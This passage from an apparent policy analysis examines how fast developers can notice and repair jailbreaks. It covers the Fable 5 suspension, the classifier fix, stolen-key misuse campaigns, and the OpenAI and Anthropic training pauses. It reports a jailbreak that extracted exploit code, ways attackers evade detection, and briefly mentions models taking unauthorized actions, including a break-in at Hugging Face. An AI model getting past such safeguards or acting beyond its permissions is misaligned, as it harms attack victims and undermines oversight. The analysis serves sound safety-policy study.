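Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, forecast in June 2026 that open models would catch up in seven to ten months, which would be between January and April 2027, and that about 18 hard months would follow. On these figures, the uplift would account for only about a third of the dangerous period. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, open models caught up in at least one part of hacking, building exploits, several months sooner than Clinton forecast. It's too soon to judge his forecast of 18 hard months, since 18 months from GLM-5.3's release would end in early 2028.

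### Why biology is different

Neither M nor F is well measured for biological weapons. AISI's lag estimate covers only hacking, and AISI says it supports no conclusions about other abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions and found that it answered them more often, and in more detail, than the US models. But CAISI measured only willingness to answer and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result can't show how much they would help an attacker.

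The SaferAI test described earlier found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks. If the lag in biology is similar to the four-month average for general ability, M is short for biology too. But one test and an analogy are weak evidence for a release decision. An open developer could also remove biological data from training and still keep up with closed models in everything else. A general benchmark would then badly underestimate M.

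F is much longer for biology than for most software. In six months, a browser with weekly updates can be updated about 26 times, but a vaccine factory that takes three years to build would be only a sixth finished. Toner's quicker measures, such as DNA screening, would not make people less vulnerable to infection once a pathogen was spreading. M will therefore almost certainly end before F, with most of the hazard still to come.

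Under Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons, rival models don't count, so M drops out and W equals F. The safeguards then have to last until defences improve.

### Which window each position needs

Someone who thinks delay is sufficient needs to forecast min(M, F) before release and use the long end of the range. For hacking, this has mostly meant M. The 2026 estimates support planning for at least seven months after a capability first appears, minus any head start for defenders, and for longer if the new model is a jump like Mythos Preview. For biology, nobody has published a range that a developer could safely use.

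A developer that relies on monitoring and withdrawal does not need the forecast, but it still has to know when M has passed so that it can relax blocks that no longer keep anything from attackers. It can learn this by testing each new open model, as AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI already do. It should test the skills an attacker would need, because a developer that looked only at an overall score could conclude that M had passed while open models still failed at long attacks.

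Critics who argue that delay protects too little need to define the window as lasting until defenses are in place. By that definition, the window for hacking could last for years in poorly maintained systems, and the window for a pathogen could last even longer. No safeguard on a hosted model has a track record that long.

Saxe and Bianco think safeguards mainly hinder defenders, and their argument depends on when real attackers reach M. A skilled group that can modify an open model may reach it on the day the weights are released, while a novice who depends on resold access to a hosted model may reach it much later. The case for lifting safeguards is therefore strongest where skilled groups are the main threat, and weakest where hosted models still bring in attackers who couldn't otherwise take part.

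## Whether a developer can notice a jailbreak and act in time

A developer that plans to react to jailbreaks has to notice one, decide that it is serious, and bring the risk back down before attackers complete their attack. Clymer and colleagues had to assume how long each step takes. Some real figures are now available from events in 2026, mostly on how fast a company can act after someone tells it about a problem.

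### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its models.

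The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the order and three days after the launch.

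### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

When Just Security wrote about the order, the government had not published it, the reason for it or its legal basis. The government's case comes mostly from what officials said afterwards.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* contains the most serious claim. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official also complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to deal with the problem. White House adviser David Sacks gave a similar account, saying that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused (Fortune, 2026).

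In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

The underlying fear was reasonable, since Anthropic had itself decided that the version with fewer safeguards was too dangerous for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to remove, the public model could pose the kind of risk that would justify government action in other industries. The US government was also worried about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia, according to a Reuters report by Thomas,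 Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the claim that it had refused to make fixes. It tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. All eight models it asked for the exploit code could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. A jailbreak that added so little capability would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

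On the technical question, the published evidence favours Anthropic, which named other models that could do the same work. The government has published no evidence that the technique unlocked more. Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic compared models only on what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which may not be everything their technique could unlock. Its post also doesn't address the claim about five other companies. Officials who have a day to decide can't easily tell a narrow jailbreak from the first sign of a universal one.

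The order probably had other causes besides the jailbreak. Trust had already fallen after Anthropic expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A government without that history might have reacted more slowly.

### The repair and the return

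Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users were already complaining about harmless requests being flagged, because Fable 5 had launched with a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

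On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence again.

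The repair took at most 18 days from the order. Part of that time went on testing and negotiation, so the engineering may have taken much less time. In 2025 Anthropic had estimated that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days.

The episode shows that a developer can cut off a hosted model within hours and block a reported technique within weeks. It provides almost no evidence about whether a developer can notice a jailbreak, because Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found. Someone with a secret universal jailbreak would not report it, and Anthropic would have nothing to train a classifier on until it found the jailbreak traffic on its own.

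The episode also did not test whether a developer would withdraw a model voluntarily. If Amazon reported the jailbreak as promptly as Herrera and Nolan were told, Anthropic already knew about it when the government stepped in, and had left the model running. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It may well have been right, but the developer therefore opposed the only withdrawal of a public model in this record.

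### Promises since June

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced the round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports described earlier. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

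These measures should shorten the time between a report and a repair, though none has a deadline. The strongest means of enforcing them is the threat of another order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

That threat could also backfire. If a minor finding can take a product off the market for almost three weeks, a company has a reason to discourage people from looking for flaws, or to argue that each finding is trivial. People who report flaws may also exploit them. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

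### How long misuse goes on before someone stops it

Developers' threat reports are the best public evidence on whether developers can notice misuse without being told about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. The cases are therefore better evidence about Anthropic's investigators than about its newest safeguards.

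Several operations lasted for weeks. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole an API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account, and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys make detection harder because the traffic appears to come from the legitimate customer.

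A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu experiments. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. The blocks limited the harm, and monitoring came later.

A blocked request can also prompt an investigation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with an application for a grant to modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic investigated the account and found a platform that was secretly giving dozens of researchers access to Claude. A universal jailbreak would remove this kind of warning, because the fooled classifier wouldn't flag the request. The developer would have to rely on slower methods, such as comparing behavior across accounts or waiting for a tip.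 For example, Anthropic first learned of a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators.

Records also help a developer notice a jailbreak. The researchers' platform had used a service that kept no data, which hid what its users were asking. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which should make this tactic less effective.

The operator of the platform was back within days of being banned. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built an offline simulation toolkit, so it could continue without Claude after Anthropic banned it. A developer may therefore respond within its own deadline and still leave attackers with most of what they wanted.

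Even very large operations can be slow to stop. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which was using the answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. In an earlier case, Anthropic caught the Chinese developer MiniMax after more than 13 million exchanges, while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A would-be weapon maker might need only dozens of answers, which are much harder to spot than millions.

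These figures measure how long the misuse lasted. Anthropic rarely says when it first noticed an operation, so outsiders can't calculate an average detection time. It also chose the most notable of the cases it had caught, which leaves out misuse that is still undetected. The typical delay could be much longer than a month.

### Holding models back before release

Developers have been more willing to delay unreleased models. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the delays to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability.

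Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Its policy already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the critical level, which seems to explain at least part of the pause. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it began before OpenAI reached that conclusion, and the policy can't be the whole explanation.

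OpenAI also published unusually exact reaction times for its monitoring system, which examines what models do during training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

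An hour is very fast, but these targets, like the 35-second stop in Control Room, cover only OpenAI's own research. The hour also starts only once the system has detected something.

Anthropic made similar decisions in the autumn. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. On November 30, Amodei disclosed two separate delays, which some headlines treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

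Only the release pause directly concerns jailbreaks. It matches the first policy in Clymer and colleagues' example, under which the developer withholds a model whose safeguards fall short. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei called the pause one of several "costly delays" and wrote that Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders can't tell from the passage how far the classifiers fell short or what result would end the pause. The training delay does not affect models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

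### The pressure to keep a model running

Withdrawing a model disrupts customers more than postponing its release, because they have already built it into their work. Anthropic's model shutdown in June frustrated technology and security companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some of them were using the models to find and fix software flaws, so the shutdown hindered defenders as well as possible attackers.

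The timing was also bad for Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public. Herrera and Nolan described the export controls as an existential threat to the company, with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX competing for its customers. A developer in that position would need to be very confident in its monitoring to switch off its best product over a jailbreak that nobody else had noticed.

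Investors may be more tolerant than this suggests. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% on the morning Amodei announced the November delays. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend, and they could also have raised the price. Investors were also reacting to a delay in future products, whereas withdrawing a current one would cut revenue immediately.

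Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The release pause supports that claim, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would voluntarily withdraw a deployed model, because a company that holds back a new model can keep selling its old ones.

### Against a one-month deadline

| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
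| Fable 5 suspension | Anthropic receives the order | Both models are offline | Under 5 hours |
| Fable 5 repair | Anthropic receives the order | The government lifts its controls | 18 days |
| Attacks with a stolen ShinyHunters key | The attacker starts using the key | The attacks with it end | About 3 weeks |
| Activist campaign on stolen keys | The campaign starts | The campaign ends | A month |
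| OpenAI research alert (target) | Monitoring picks up a problem | Staff pause the activity | Up to an hour |
| Grace period in the example safety case | A test puts the risk above the threshold | The risk is back below it | 1 month |

The Fable 5 repair fits within the one-month grace period, with about 12 days to spare. This comparison makes Anthropic's response look slightly better than it was, because the model was offline during the repair. Had it stayed online, attackers could have used the technique until the new classifier was ready.

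A response is quick enough if n + g < s, where n is the time to notice the jailbreak, g is the time to repair it, and s is the time until risk crosses the threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, s was about 90 days, so an 18-day repair would leave the developer up to about 72 days to notice the jailbreak. Misuse that lasted three weeks to a month would fall within that limit. A response at the speed seen in 2026 might therefore be fast enough for a slow weapons project like the simulated one, if a developer could spot a hidden jailbreak as quickly as Anthropic stopped the operations in the threat report. That is a big assumption, because the attackers in that report had mostly not defeated safeguards as strong as Fable 5's.

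The grace period also starts only when the developer's own estimate of risk crosses its threshold. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was dangerous at all, and there was no published threshold for Fable 5 to settle the question. An argument over severity could use up much of the month.

For hacking, the same reaction times look far too slow. In one of the ShinyHunters attacks, the intruders used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacker tried to break into roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If a universal jailbreak gave such attackers much stronger help, a developer that noticed within a day and switched the model off five hours later would still be too late to protect the first victims, and there would be many more victims if it kept the model online during an 18-day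 repair.
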